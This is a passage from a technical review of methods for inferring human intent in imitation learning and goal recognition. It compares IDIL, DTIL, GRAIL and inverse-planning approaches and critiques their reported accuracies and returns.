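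Seo and Unhelkar use IQ-Learn for both updates because it avoids adversarial training, though any imitation learner for ordinary policies would work. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) independently support this preference in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*. They automatically tuned a range of imitation learners in a common set-up, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

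IDIL re-infers the intents after every 200 updates, or once per 1,000 steps of practice. Seo and Unhelkar allowed up to six million steps, so the intent labels could change thousands of times during training. This much practice requires a simulator, and in a task with a human partner the simulator has to include the partner. In Movers, they treated the scripted partner as part of the environment.

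### Why there are two updates

The full objective is to match how often the demonstrator is in state $s$, takes action $a$, has intent $x$ and had intent $x^-$ one step earlier. Seo and Unhelkar show that matching two simpler measures, $\rho(s,a,x)$ and $\rho(s,x,x^-)$, is enough.

The red-blue example shows why. Suppose that in a certain state, "wants red and moves left" has an occupancy of 0.04 and "wants red and moves right" has 0.01. When the intent is red, the policy then moves left with probability 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If "wanted red and still does" has an occupancy of 0.045 and "wanted red and now wants blue" has 0.005, red persists with probability 0.045/0.05 = 0.9. The two measures therefore determine $\pi$ and $\zeta$, which determine everything else about the model's behaviour.

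Seo and Unhelkar also built a variant, IDIL-J, that optimises the full objective directly. It learns one value for each combination of state, previous intent, current intent and action. With four intents and six actions, this gives $4 \times 4 \times 6 = 96$ values per state. IDIL needs $4 \times 6 = 24$ for the policy and $4 \times 4 = 16$ for the dynamics, or 40 in total. IDIL has built into it that the previous intent affects the action only through the current one, which IDIL-J has to learn from data.

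IDIL-J also needs an extra stage of optimisation to recover $\pi$ and $\zeta$ from its single function. For discrete actions, that stage uses an approximation to pass gradients through random choices, and Seo and Unhelkar suspect that this approximation hurt IDIL-J's results. IDIL can compute a discrete policy directly from its learned values.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Splitting the problem means that an update to the policy could worsen the match in intent switching, or the reverse. Seo and Unhelkar give conditions under which this doesn't happen and the full loss never rises from one round to the next.

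One condition is that each policy update is very small, which a low learning rate can roughly ensure. The other is that three estimates of the demonstrator's occupancy nearly agree. The first uses the recordings with their inferred intents. The second replaces the recorded actions with the current policy's choices, and the third also replaces the intent switches with the current model's.

The condition on the estimates is hard to meet. If people labelled "red" move left 80 per cent of the time in the recordings, but the current policy moves left only half of the time, the estimates disagree. They would agree exactly only if the current model already reproduced the labelled recordings. So the theorem describes the end of training, when the model nearly fits its own labels, much better than the start.

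The proof also assumes that the inferred intents are distributed according to their posterior probabilities, but the algorithm gives each recording only its most probable sequence of intents. In the red-blue example, that sequence had a posterior probability of only 0.48, yet IDIL would train on it as if it were certain.

Even when the conditions hold, Seo and Unhelkar guarantee only a local optimum, and only for an objective computed from the intents the model infers. If an early version of the model almost never selects intent 2, the Viterbi step will label nearly everything as intent 1, and the next updates will reinforce this imbalance. The theorem does not rule out the algorithm getting stuck there. Seo and Unhelkar note that a stronger result is possible when every recording has true labels, since the algorithm then has no intents to infer. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether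 IDIL finds the right intents with few labels.

### The accuracy scores

Seo and Unhelkar tested this on four tasks. MultiGoals-3 and MultiGoals-5 are versions of the landmark task with three and five landmarks, and OneMover is a single-agent version of Movers. For each of these three tasks, they wrote a scripted expert, generated 100 demonstrations and used half for training and half for testing. For the fourth task, Movers, they used the 66 human recordings described earlier. Every learner received the true intents for 20 per cent of the training recordings, or ten in each scripted task and about nine in Movers.

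| Task | Uniform guess | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoals-3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| MultiGoals-5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| OneMover | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Movers (human) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

IDIL is ahead on every task, but its lead is much less certain on the human recordings. For Movers, Seo and Unhelkar report spreads of ±0.1 for IDIL and ±0.3 for Option-GAIL. If these are standard deviations over three training runs, as they appear to be, IDIL's lead of 0.22 over Option-GAIL is only about 1.2 standard errors, and its lead over IDIL-J is about 1.5 standard errors. On the scripted tasks, IDIL's leads over Option-GAIL are several times their standard errors.

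All three learners are generative and use the same $\pi$ and $\zeta$, so the table compares ways of training a generative model. It provides little evidence about the second premise if "rivals" includes the missing classifier. A classifier could be tried with ten labelled recordings, which would give it roughly a thousand labelled steps in MultiGoals-5, though that might not be enough.

The comparison with Option-GAIL is also uneven. Seo and Unhelkar chose IDIL's hyperparameters by grid search but took Option-GAIL's from the original paper. Option-GAIL didn't support discrete tasks, so they adapted it for OneMover and Movers, and they suspect that the large inputs this created overwhelmed its classifier. The adaptation can't explain Option-GAIL's poor scores on MultiGoals, where states and actions are continuous, but a lack of tuning might. Arulkumaran and Lillrank tuned all their algorithms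 for this reason.

IDIL-J is a closer comparison because it also uses IQ-Learn. The drop from 0.93 to 0.64 on MultiGoals-3 suggests that the split helps a lot. But IDIL also has a separate network for each intent, while IDIL-J feeds the intents into one shared network. A version of IDIL with shared networks would show how much of the improvement comes from the split.

### Return beside accuracy

Here are the returns on the same tasks. The Option-GAIL and IDIL figures are for the versions that received some labels, as in the accuracy table.

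| Task | Expert | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL | IDIL's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoals-3 | 22.3 | 6.1 | −4.9 | 22.3 | 0.93 |
| MultiGoals-5 | 40.1 | −10.9 | −12.1 | 32.8 | 0.83 |
| OneMover | −46.8 | −45.7 | −200 | −46.0 | 0.62 |
| Movers (human) | −67.6 | −65.6 | −200 | −68.2 | 0.60 |

On Movers, IQ-Learn does as well as the human players but has no variable for intent. It can pick one workable order for the boxes and stick to it. A return of −200 on this task appears to mean the learner never finished, since people took about 68 steps and scored about −68. Option-GAIL never finished either, but its accuracy of 0.38 is above a uniform guess.

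IDIL's own results also show that intent accuracy doesn't rise and fall with return. On OneMover, IDIL equals the expert's return but infers the wrong intent at 38 per cent of time steps. On MultiGoals-5, it infers the wrong intent at only 17 per cent but falls well short of the expert's return. The two tasks have different numbers of intents, so their accuracies aren't strictly comparable.

IDIL probably falls short on MultiGoals-5 because its state doesn't include the landmarks already visited. Seo and Unhelkar describe the state as the agent's position. The scripted expert keeps track of visited landmarks, but IDIL's dynamics depend only on the position and the previous intent. At a landmark, these indicate little more than where the agent has just been, so it will sometimes go back to a landmark that no longer gives a reward.

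A rough calculation supports this. With five landmarks, the expert's return of 40.1 implies about 99 steps, or 20 per trip. An agent that picks at random among the other four landmarks each time needs about 9.3 trips to visit all five. That takes about 185 steps and gives a return of 31.5, close to IDIL's 32.8. With four landmarks, the same calculation predicts 22.3, and IDIL got 24.6. With two landmarks, the agent needs to remember only its previous intent, and IDIL matched the expert.

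Poor memory harms IDIL's inference accuracy less than its return. IDIL may predict the wrong destination when the expert leaves a landmark, but the expert's next few movements let it correct the mistake. It gets no such correction when it acts for itself, and its return depends on choosing good intents.

The returns are probably somewhat too high as well. Seo and Unhelkar evaluated each learner every 20,000 practice steps, averaged eight episodes and reported the best average from the whole training run. If these averages vary randomly around a steady level, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above it. Reporting the best average favours unstable learners, so it probably understates IDIL's lead over Option-GAIL. But someone without access to the true reward, the usual situation in imitation learning, couldn't tell when the learner was at its best. Seo and Unhelkar also don't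 say whether the accuracies come from the same point in training, so a return and an accuracy in the same row may describe different versions of the model.

### Would simple rules have done as well?

IDIL very probably received complete recordings in the accuracy test, though Seo and Unhelkar don't say so outright. The only inference procedure they describe, the Viterbi step, uses the whole sequence, and they state in a later paper that they used the same step to test IDIL's successor. The scores are therefore best read as hindsight accuracy.

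Inferring intent in the scripted tasks is easy when the whole recording is available. As with the outcome labels discussed earlier, a program could look up the next landmark the MultiGoals agent stops at and be right almost every time. IDIL's accuracy of 0.93 is therefore evidence that it learned sensible intents from ten labelled recordings, but not that it solved a hard recognition problem. Online accuracy would be more informative, and computing it would take only a forward pass through the same $\pi$ and $\zeta$.

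OneMover has a strong baseline even without hindsight. Its four intents are the three boxes and the drop-off point. If the expert always takes a box it is holding to the drop-off point, and fetching takes about as long as carrying, then always guessing "drop-off point" would be right about half of the time, compared with the listed baseline of 0.25. A better rule guesses "drop-off point" when the agent is holding a box and otherwise picks at random among the remaining boxes. While the agent is fetching, this rule would be right a third of the time for the first box, half of the time for the second and always for the last. Overall, it would be right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for IDIL.

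These are only estimates from the task description, but they fit the earlier BTIL comparison, where even a policy that ignored intent scored well once it had the true dynamics. In tasks like these, the state reveals much of the intent.

The players in the human recordings don't follow such clean rules, because they can change their minds. Errors in the labels presumably lower the score too, but they can't explain most of the gap between 0.60 and 1, since BTIL matched the same labels much more closely when trained on fully labelled recordings.

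IDIL also had the correct list of intents in all four tests. Seo and Unhelkar say their method's key limitation is that it needs a known, finite list. They also ran IDIL with four intents on robot-walking tasks where the demonstrators had no changing intents. Its returns stayed close to the expert's, so surplus intents don't seem to harm task performance. Those tasks had no true intent labels, so the results can't show how a wrong list affects inference.

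### DTIL and the older method that infers better

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extends IDIL to teams whose members see only their surroundings. Its algorithm, Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), learns a $\pi$ and a $\zeta$ for each member, again with IQ-Learn. The hidden variable is now the member's subtask, such as which conveyor belt to work at. Seo and Unhelkar had to prove new versions of IDIL's theorems because the originals assume everyone sees the full state.

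They tested inference on four two-person tasks with scripted teams. They used 50 demonstrations for training, with labels for 20 per cent of that data, and 100 for testing. In the two Multi-Jobs tasks, workers get distracted if they meet at the same belt. In Flood, the workers rescue people from four disaster sites, some of which need both workers. The table shows the accuracy for the first and second team member. BTIL, the 2022 method, stores its policies as tables, so it can't handle the continuous Multi-Jobs tasks.

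| Task | Uniform guess | Option-GAIL for teams | BTIL | DTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Jobs-2 | 0.50 | 0.61, 0.63 | n/a | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Multi-Jobs-3 | 0.33 | 0.49, 0.68 | n/a | 0.78, 0.72 |
| Movers (scripted) | 0.25 | 0.35, 0.46 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| Flood | 0.25 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.61, 0.57 |

BTIL, the older method, infers intent clearly better than DTIL on Movers and about equally well on Flood, but it performs both tasks very poorly. Its return on Movers is −150, the worst of any method, while DTIL matches the expert at −99. On Flood, BTIL scores 0.6, compared with 4.9 for DTIL and 4.6 for the expert.

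This is the clearest separation of the two scores in either paper, and it has a plausible explanation. Seo and Unhelkar point out that BTIL learns only from recordings, without practising, so its errors compound when it acts, as they do in behavioural cloning. But to infer someone else's subtask, it needs a good model of behaviour only in the situations that experts visit.

Movers also has about a million possible observations per worker, and 50 demonstrations of about 100 steps cover at most 5,000 of them. BTIL's score of 0.90 suggests that the scripted teams stay within a small part of that space. Human teams might reach more of it, and a table can't generalise to observations missing from the demonstrations. Seo and Unhelkar stress that BTIL can't scale to larger tasks.

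They justify measuring accuracy because a model closer to the expert's should predict the expert's subtasks better. BTIL's results show that the reverse doesn't follow, since its accuracy is excellent on Movers but it is poor at generating whole sessions. IQ-Learn, trained separately for each team member, performs well without a variable for the subtask, scoring −107 on Movers and beating the expert on Flood with 5.6.

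DTIL's scores are also hindsight scores, and none were measured on human data. So the 22 human test recordings in the IDIL paper are still the only human data on which Seo and Unhelkar report inference accuracy for either algorithm. DTIL's 0.78 on Movers can't be read as an improvement on IDIL's 0.60, because the demonstrators, the number of intents and the observations all differ.

Two recent papers on related methods use different measures. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) describes CIRL, an algorithm that infers which state the demonstrator is trying to reach and updates a posterior over goals during the demonstration. The paper's "imitation score", however, is the fraction of the expert's reward that the learner earns. Like the transfer scores described earlier, it doesn't distinguish inferring the wrong goal from failing to reach the right one.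 Comparing the posterior with the true goal at each step would show whether the inference was wrong.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents MIMIC, a method for imitating varied human behaviour, and measures both success and variety. On a task called Aligning, one version of MIMIC succeeds 80 per cent of the time with an entropy of 0.42, where higher entropy means more varied behaviour. Another version succeeds 72 per cent of the time with an entropy of 0.61. Behavioural cloning succeeds 66 per cent of the time with an entropy of 0.47, so the more successful version of MIMIC is less varied than plain cloning, which you couldn't tell from success rates alone. Entropy measures only the behaviour a model produces, and BTIL's results on Movers are a reason not to infer from that behaviour how well the model would recognise what a person is doing.

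## Assumed rationality and copied behaviour as sources of the likelihood

The learners in the previous section all estimate $\pi(a \mid s, x)$, the probability of each action under each intent, from recordings. An older approach needs no recordings because it calculates these probabilities from the assumption that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. The two approaches can give different intents for the same movement.

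### Deriving the likelihood from a goal

Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that reach it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe the reverse, in which an observer starts from the actions and works back to the goal with Bayes' rule. The likelihood comes from a softmax formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp[\beta\, Q_g(s,a)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\beta\, Q_g(s,a')]}.$$

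Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$, defined as the negative of the expected cost of reaching $g$ that way. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks higher-value actions. When $\beta = 0$, all actions are equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the best one.

Suppose the red block is three steps to the left of the hand, the blue one is three steps to the right, and each step carries a penalty of 1. For a person who wants red, the total penalty is 3 if they start left and 5 if they start right, because they have to come back. The difference is 2, so they start left with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$, or 0.88 when $\beta = 1$. Someone who wants blue starts left with probability 0.12. The observer can calculate both likelihoods without any demonstrations.

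IQ-Learn's policy has the same form, since it is proportional to $\exp Q$. Any policy that gives every action some probability has this form when $Q$ is the policy's logarithm, so the softmax alone assumes almost nothing about people. The observer assumes rationality by calculating $Q$ from the cost of reaching a goal instead of learning it from what people did.

### Evidence from human observers

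Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way when they watch someone else. Participants saw a dot move through a simple maze and heard that it was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. In one experiment, the animation paused partway and 16 people judged how likely each of three marked goals was. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people watched up to four complete paths and judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point.

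The table shows how closely four models correlated with people's average judgements.

| Model of the alien | Judging at a pause | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest heading only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

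The hindsight column supports including intent dynamics in a model, because people thought the alien had changed its mind and neither fixed-goal model can represent that. But the model with changing goals did badly at predicting new routes, because it explained a regular detour as a random change of goal and then predicted more random changes. IDIL's $\zeta$ depends on the state, so it could in principle learn that people often stop at a particular place.

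The last row shows why high correlations need to be read with caution. The heading rule uses only the latest movement, yet it gets 0.96 and 0.91 in the first two experiments, because on most paths the latest movement points to the right answer. The models differ on a small number of harder paths. In some mazes, for example, the wall had a gap, but the alien went around the wall instead of through the gap. It then reached a point where its recent movement fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap, while the heading rule rated the two goals almost equally.

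These correlations measure agreement with observers. The researchers drew the alien's path, so it had no intent of its own, and the experiments can't show how often human judgements of intent are right. If people overestimate how efficiently others behave, a model with the same bias will match their judgements and still infer the wrong intent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that our mental models of behaviour may be simpler than behaviour itself, just as our mental models of moving objects are simpler than the actual physics.

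### Planners and trial and error

In robotics and planning research, the same idea goes by the name of plan recognition or goal recognition. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, obtain the likelihood from two calls to an ordinary planning program for each goal. One call finds the cheapest plan that reaches goal $G$ and includes the observed actions $O$. The other finds the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ without following them. If $\Delta$ is the first cost minus the second, then

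$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}.$$

Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and it starts by going up. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. The agent could have started sideways towards either side goal without lengthening its path, so $\Delta = 0$ and the likelihood is 0.5. Reaching the middle goal without first going up would take two extra steps, one aside and one back, so $\Delta = -2$ and the likelihood is 0.88 with $\beta = 1$. If the goals were equally likely at the start, the middle one now has a probability of 0.47, and the others have 0.27 each. The upward move is efficient for all three goals, but it was most predictable under the middle one.

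Ramírez and Geffner's earlier version, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), kept only those goals for which some optimal plan contained the observed actions. This fails in their example of an agent that wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. No optimal plan for any goal contains its path, so the earlier version rules out all six, including the one the agent eventually reaches. With the softer formula, the leading goals change as the agent moves, and the correct one leads by the eleventh step.

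The softer formula is also an approximation, because it considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If four plans of equal cost reach a goal and one of them fits the observations, the formula gives a likelihood of one half, although counting the plans would give one quarter. Ramírez and Geffner defend this as reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans have no ties.

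Planning also takes time. In a task where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, each inference requires 40 planning runs. After half of the actions, an optimal planner always ranked the true word among the top candidates but took about 24 minutes. A greedy planner took under a minute but ranked the true word that highly only 54 per cent of the time. The hidden plans were optimal, so the assumption of rationality was correct. The greedy planner failed because it computed a rational agent's actions inaccurately.

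Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, can replace the planner. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces GRAQL, which uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to learn a table of action values for each goal. Training can take more computation than running a planner, but it happens only once, before any inference. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) presents DRACO, which uses neural networks and so can handle continuous movements. Neither method needs a hand-written model of the environment. Both still derive each goal's policy from what would achieve that goal, so they too rely on people being roughly efficient.

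### One copied policy per goal

Elhadad and colleagues object that people depart from efficiency in consistent ways. In their example, a person's workplace lies southeast of home and a grocery store lies northeast. A shortest route to either place can start east, but this person usually goes to the store by heading north, through a park. An observer that assumes only efficiency learns nothing about the destination from a walk east. Suppose earlier recordings show the person starting east on half of the trips to work and on a tenth of the trips to the store. If the two trips are equally common, the probability that a person starting east is going to work is $0.5/(0.5+0.1) = 0.83$.

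Their algorithm, GRAIL, learns each goal's policy $\pi_g$ only from recordings with that goal's label. It ranks the goals by this score:

$$\text{score}_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of observed actions. The highest score wins.

If actions are normally distributed around the policy's choice with variance $\sigma^2$, multiplying this score by $T/2\sigma^2$ gives the log-likelihood, up to an additive constant. GRAIL never estimates $\sigma^2$, so its scores don't give probabilities.

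The squared error can also mislead when a person has two ways of doing the same thing. Suppose people fetching red go around a cup equally often on the left, an action of −1, and on the right, an action of +1. A policy that outputs the average action outputs 0, so when someone goes right, the squared error under red is 1. If people fetching blue always start with an action of 0.2, the error under blue is 0.64. GRAIL would choose blue, although nobody fetching blue has moved that far right. A policy that represented the probability of each route would avoid this mistake.

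**Biased but efficient paths.** Elhadad and colleagues first tested GRAIL with a simulated agent on a small grid. The agent starts halfway up the left side, with one goal at the top right and another at the bottom right. It always reaches the top goal by going north and then east, and the bottom goal by going east and then south. They trained the policies in three ways: behavioural cloning, GAIL, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which also learns a reward function. After 20 to 40 per cent of the path, all three versions had an $F_1$ of 1.0, while GRAQL scored about 0.3 to 0.5.

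The test is very easy for an observer that has seen the agent before, because the agent's first move reveals the goal. GRAQL also did worse than an observer that assumes rationality has to. Going north takes the agent away from the bottom goal, so an exact inverse planner would identify the top goal immediately. It would have to guess only when the agent went east, so it would be right 75 per cent of the time, for an average $F_1$ of about 0.73. GRAQL's much lower score probably has something to do with its training, which was mostly on routes that start east. The gap between GRAIL and GRAQL therefore exaggerates how much worse an observer does by assuming that people are efficient.

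In the next test, the agent made needless turns before each action but kept to the same route. The table compares $F_1$ for these paths with $F_1$ for shortest paths, both after 30 per cent of the path.

| Agent's behaviour | Goals | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Shortest paths | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
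| Shortest paths | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Needless turns | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Needless turns | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAQL leads with two or four goals when the agent takes shortest paths, and it also leads in these cases after 10 and 20 per cent of the path. It falls behind when the agent wastes moves and there are many goals. Cloning leads GRAQL in the bottom row by about 2.7 standard errors, judging by the spread over ten runs. Most gaps between the best methods on shortest paths are around one standard error or less.

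The tests are also small. Elhadad and colleagues recorded ten paths for each of six goals and used seven per goal for training, which left 18 for testing. They scored GRAQL with KL-divergence, but *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* reports that another of its measures, MaxUtil, works better when there is noise. GRAQL might therefore have done better on the wasteful paths with MaxUtil. An exact softmax observer might also have lost little accuracy on those paths, because a needless turn is about equally wasteful whatever the goal.

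In another test, a simulated robot arm reached for one of four targets, and the observer saw only 2 per cent of the movement. With noise in the arm's actions, the cloned policies did best and DRACO did poorly. The results without noise are less clear. Elhadad and colleagues write in their introduction that GRAIL matched or fell slightly short of the method based on reinforcement learning, but in their results they write that every version of GRAIL beat it.

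On the grid, cloning took about five seconds of training per goal, compared with about 300 for GRAQL. These figures exclude the time spent giving demonstrations, which would matter more with people than with simulated agents. The researchers scripted all of the biases in these tests and used the same script for the training and test paths. The results show that copying works when a habit is stable and somebody has recorded it, but the tests didn't measure how stable human habits are.

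### Why cloning can infer intent here

One of the best versions of GRAIL uses cloning, although Seo and Unhelkar left cloning out of their intent comparison. Their reason, as noted earlier, applies only to a cloned policy that receives no intents. Elhadad and colleagues supply the intents through goal labels, so their separate policies together amount to $\pi(a \mid s, x)$, where $x$ selects the policy.

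GRAIL still doesn't model how intent changes over time. Its score averages over the whole observed path, so ten steps towards red followed by three towards blue will usually still count as red. If the policies output action probabilities, the observer could fix this without retraining by using those probabilities in the step-by-step Bayesian update and adding an estimate of how often people switch goals. Each training recording could still have a single goal, which is much easier to label than every step of a recording with several goals.

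### Errors from a wrong model of rationality

The simplest mistake is using the wrong $\beta$. In the example with blocks on either side of the hand, suppose $\beta$ is really 0.5 but the observer uses 2. One leftward step then raises the probability of red to 0.98 instead of 0.73. The observer still ranks red first, so its accuracy doesn't suffer at this step, but it is far too confident.

A fitted $\beta$ can also hide a different fault in the model. For judgements at a pause, the fixed-goal model of Baker and colleagues fitted best with $\beta = 0.5$, and the changing-goal model with $\beta = 2$. The fixed-goal model cannot represent a change of mind, so it has to treat a change of direction as noise. A low fitted value is therefore weak evidence that people act erratically.

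Consistent habits are worse because they can reverse the ranking of the goals. Suppose a cup stands next to the red block, and one person always swings to the right before fetching red to avoid knocking over the cup. The observer's cost function ignores the cup. With $\beta = 1$, the first step to the right favours blue by a factor of 7.4 and a second raises this to 55, so the observer grows more confident in the wrong answer. A policy copied from this person would give the swing a high probability when the goal is red. If the person also starts right when fetching blue, an observer using that policy would correctly remain undecided until the hand turned back.

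One could keep the assumption of rationality and add the cup to the cost function, but that requires knowing what the person is avoiding. It also doesn't help when a person behaves oddly because they failed to notice something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study this case. Their model assumes that a driver pays attention to some set of objects $C$ and then plans optimally as if nothing else were there. The probability of each set is

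$$\pi_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big[V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s, C)\big].$$

The first term is how well the resulting plan would really turn out. The second is a penalty of one unit for each object attended to, and $H_\lambda$ represents the driver's habits of attention, such as a tendency to overlook ice. The observer estimates $\lambda$ by finding the value that makes the recorded driving most probable, summing over all the sets of objects the driver might have attended to.

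Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver pays full attention, so it has to explain the effects of inattention by what the driver wants. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice and let the standard method add rewards for driving on it. Even with these rewards, the method fitted the driving poorly. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted policy crossed one and largely avoided the other. The fitted policy was also noisier and sometimes never reached the destination. An observer using such a model could easily mistake the driver's inattention for a preference for ice.

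Across 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, the estimates of attention habits were good for ice and traffic cones but much less reliable for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even drivers with a strong tendency to ignore parked cars usually planned around them, so their behaviour showed little sign of the tendency. Banerjee and colleagues also recovered attention habits in ten scenes from real traffic. In these scenes, the other cars followed recorded human paths but a trained program drove the car under study, so the method has not yet been tested on human drivers.

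This is also the reverse of intent inference, since Banerjee and colleagues assume that the observer knows the driver's goal and must infer the bias. In practice, a robot would often know neither the goal nor the bias. Someone who walks past the red block may not want it or may not have seen it, and a single recording might not be enough to tell which. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating both together for later work.

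### Intents written as programs

The methods so far choose from a list of goals that somebody wrote in advance. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) generate the candidates with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. After the robot sees one to three demonstrations, the model generates possible intents as short computer programs, such as one that puts all the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. A program can specify goals, the order of subgoals and constraints that must hold throughout.

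A planning system then tests how sensible the demonstration would have been if each program $E$ were the true intent:

$$p(\tau \mid E) = \sum_{\hat\pi} p(\tau \mid \hat\pi, E)\, p(\hat\pi \mid E).$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded motion and $\hat\pi$ is a plan, such as picking up the spatula and then the brush. The first factor measures how likely someone is to carry out the plan with those movements, and it falls as the movements become more wasteful. The second measures how likely someone with this intent is to choose that plan. Computing these factors exactly would take too long, so Zandonati and colleagues use an approximation. The vision-language model receives the scores and proposes better programs, and the cycle repeats.

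The likelihood has to favour specific programs, or the robot would infer a vague one. Suppose a person puts two utensils in a pot, always in order of size. "Put the utensils in the pot" allows either order, so it gives each demonstration a probability of one half. The likelihood favours the program that specifies the order by only two to one after one demonstration, but by eight to one after three.

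This design combines the two sources in an unusual way, basing the likelihood on assumed rationality and taking the candidate intents from a model trained on a great deal of human text and images. The model can therefore propose that someone is sorting utensils by size without having seen that person do so before. But if a person moves in an odd way that no program describes, the planner will still count it as waste.

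Zandonati and colleagues report that their method's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 points higher with three, than that of methods in which a vision-language model plans without these rationality scores. As in the transfer tests described earlier, success depends on carrying out the task as well as inferring the intent. The robot can only pick up, move and place objects, so execution probably fails less often than it would in a kitchen.

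### New goals and real habits

An inverse planner can immediately calculate a likelihood for a new goal, such as a green block, and can account for a new wall between the hand and the block. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented prediction in new situations as a use of the approach. GRAIL and the AMM first need recordings of people pursuing the new goal. DRACO's networks might transfer to new goals, according to *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, but they would transfer an assumption of efficiency rather than anyone's habits.

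The choice therefore depends on how often the goals change and how unusual the people's behaviour is. Learning from copied behaviour makes sense for a robot that works with the same person at the same bench for months, but assuming efficiency is usually the better starting point for a robot in a public building, where it meets strangers with unfamiliar goals.

A robot can also begin with one source and move gradually to the other. Let $n(a)$ be the number of times people with intent $x$ took action $a$ in state $s$, and let $n$ be the total for all actions. A simple estimate is

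$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,x) = \frac{n(a) + k\,\pi_{\text{plan}}(a \mid s,x)}{n + k},$$

where $\pi_{\text{plan}}$ is the softmax policy and $k$ sets how many recordings the assumption of efficiency is worth. Take the person who swings right to avoid the cup, with $k = 10$. Before any recordings, the estimated probability of starting right when they want red is 0.12. After 20 recordings in which they always start right, it is 0.71. Elhadad and colleagues compare copying with assumed efficiency but don't test a blend of the two.

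The blend cannot apply a habit learned from reaches for the red block to reaches for the green one. Even after twenty recordings of red, if the cup is also next to the green block, the blend will again predict that the person reaches straight past the cup. Someone watching would guess that the person is careful around cups and expect the same swing. A robot could make that inference only if it learned what causes the habit. The model of Banerjee and colleagues does this for attention, since a tendency to overlook ice applies on any street. But the researcher has to list the possible causes in advance, and the list would not include superstition as a reason for avoiding ice patches.

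## Why matching behaviour does not settle intent

A detour around a cup might come from caution, from superstition or from a dislike of noise, and recordings of the detour may fit all three equally well. Intent raises the same difficulty. The argument has two premises:

1. Models with different intents can produce the same observable behaviour.
2. Without labels, an imitation learner receives only observable behaviour.

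A learner can therefore match the behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong intents. The second premise only describes unlabelled recordings, so the conclusion depends on the first premise and on what counts as "the same behaviour". For example, two people can take each action equally often but in a different order.

### A task with two buttons

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons at every time step. Nothing else changes, so the task has a single state. A committed person picks a button at random when the episode begins and presses it until the end. A coin tosser picks a button at random before every press.

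| | Committed person | Coin tosser |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of "press left" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of left, left, left | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Probability of left, right, left | 0 | 0.125 |

Suppose one person chooses left or right by a fair coin flip and presses that button every time, while another flips the coin before each press. At any given step, each presses left with probability one half, so their occupancy measures are equal whatever the discount factor. A learner that matches only occupancy can't tell them apart, but the sequence of presses soon distinguishes them. Ten lefts in a row are 512 times as likely from the first person, and a single change of button rules that person out.

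The harder ambiguity remains even after an observer has seen every sequence. Here are three models of the coin tosser:

- **One intent:** the person wants to press something and doesn't care which button.
- **Fresh intents:** the person forms a new intent, "left" or "right", before every press and always acts on it.
- **Idle intents:** the person has an intent, "left" or "right", but presses at random anyway.

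All three models give every sequence of $h$ presses a probability of $2^{-h}$, so an observer cannot tell them apart by collecting more recordings. They still disagree about intent. After a press on the left, the fresh-intent model makes "left" certain, while the idle-intent model leaves its probability unchanged.

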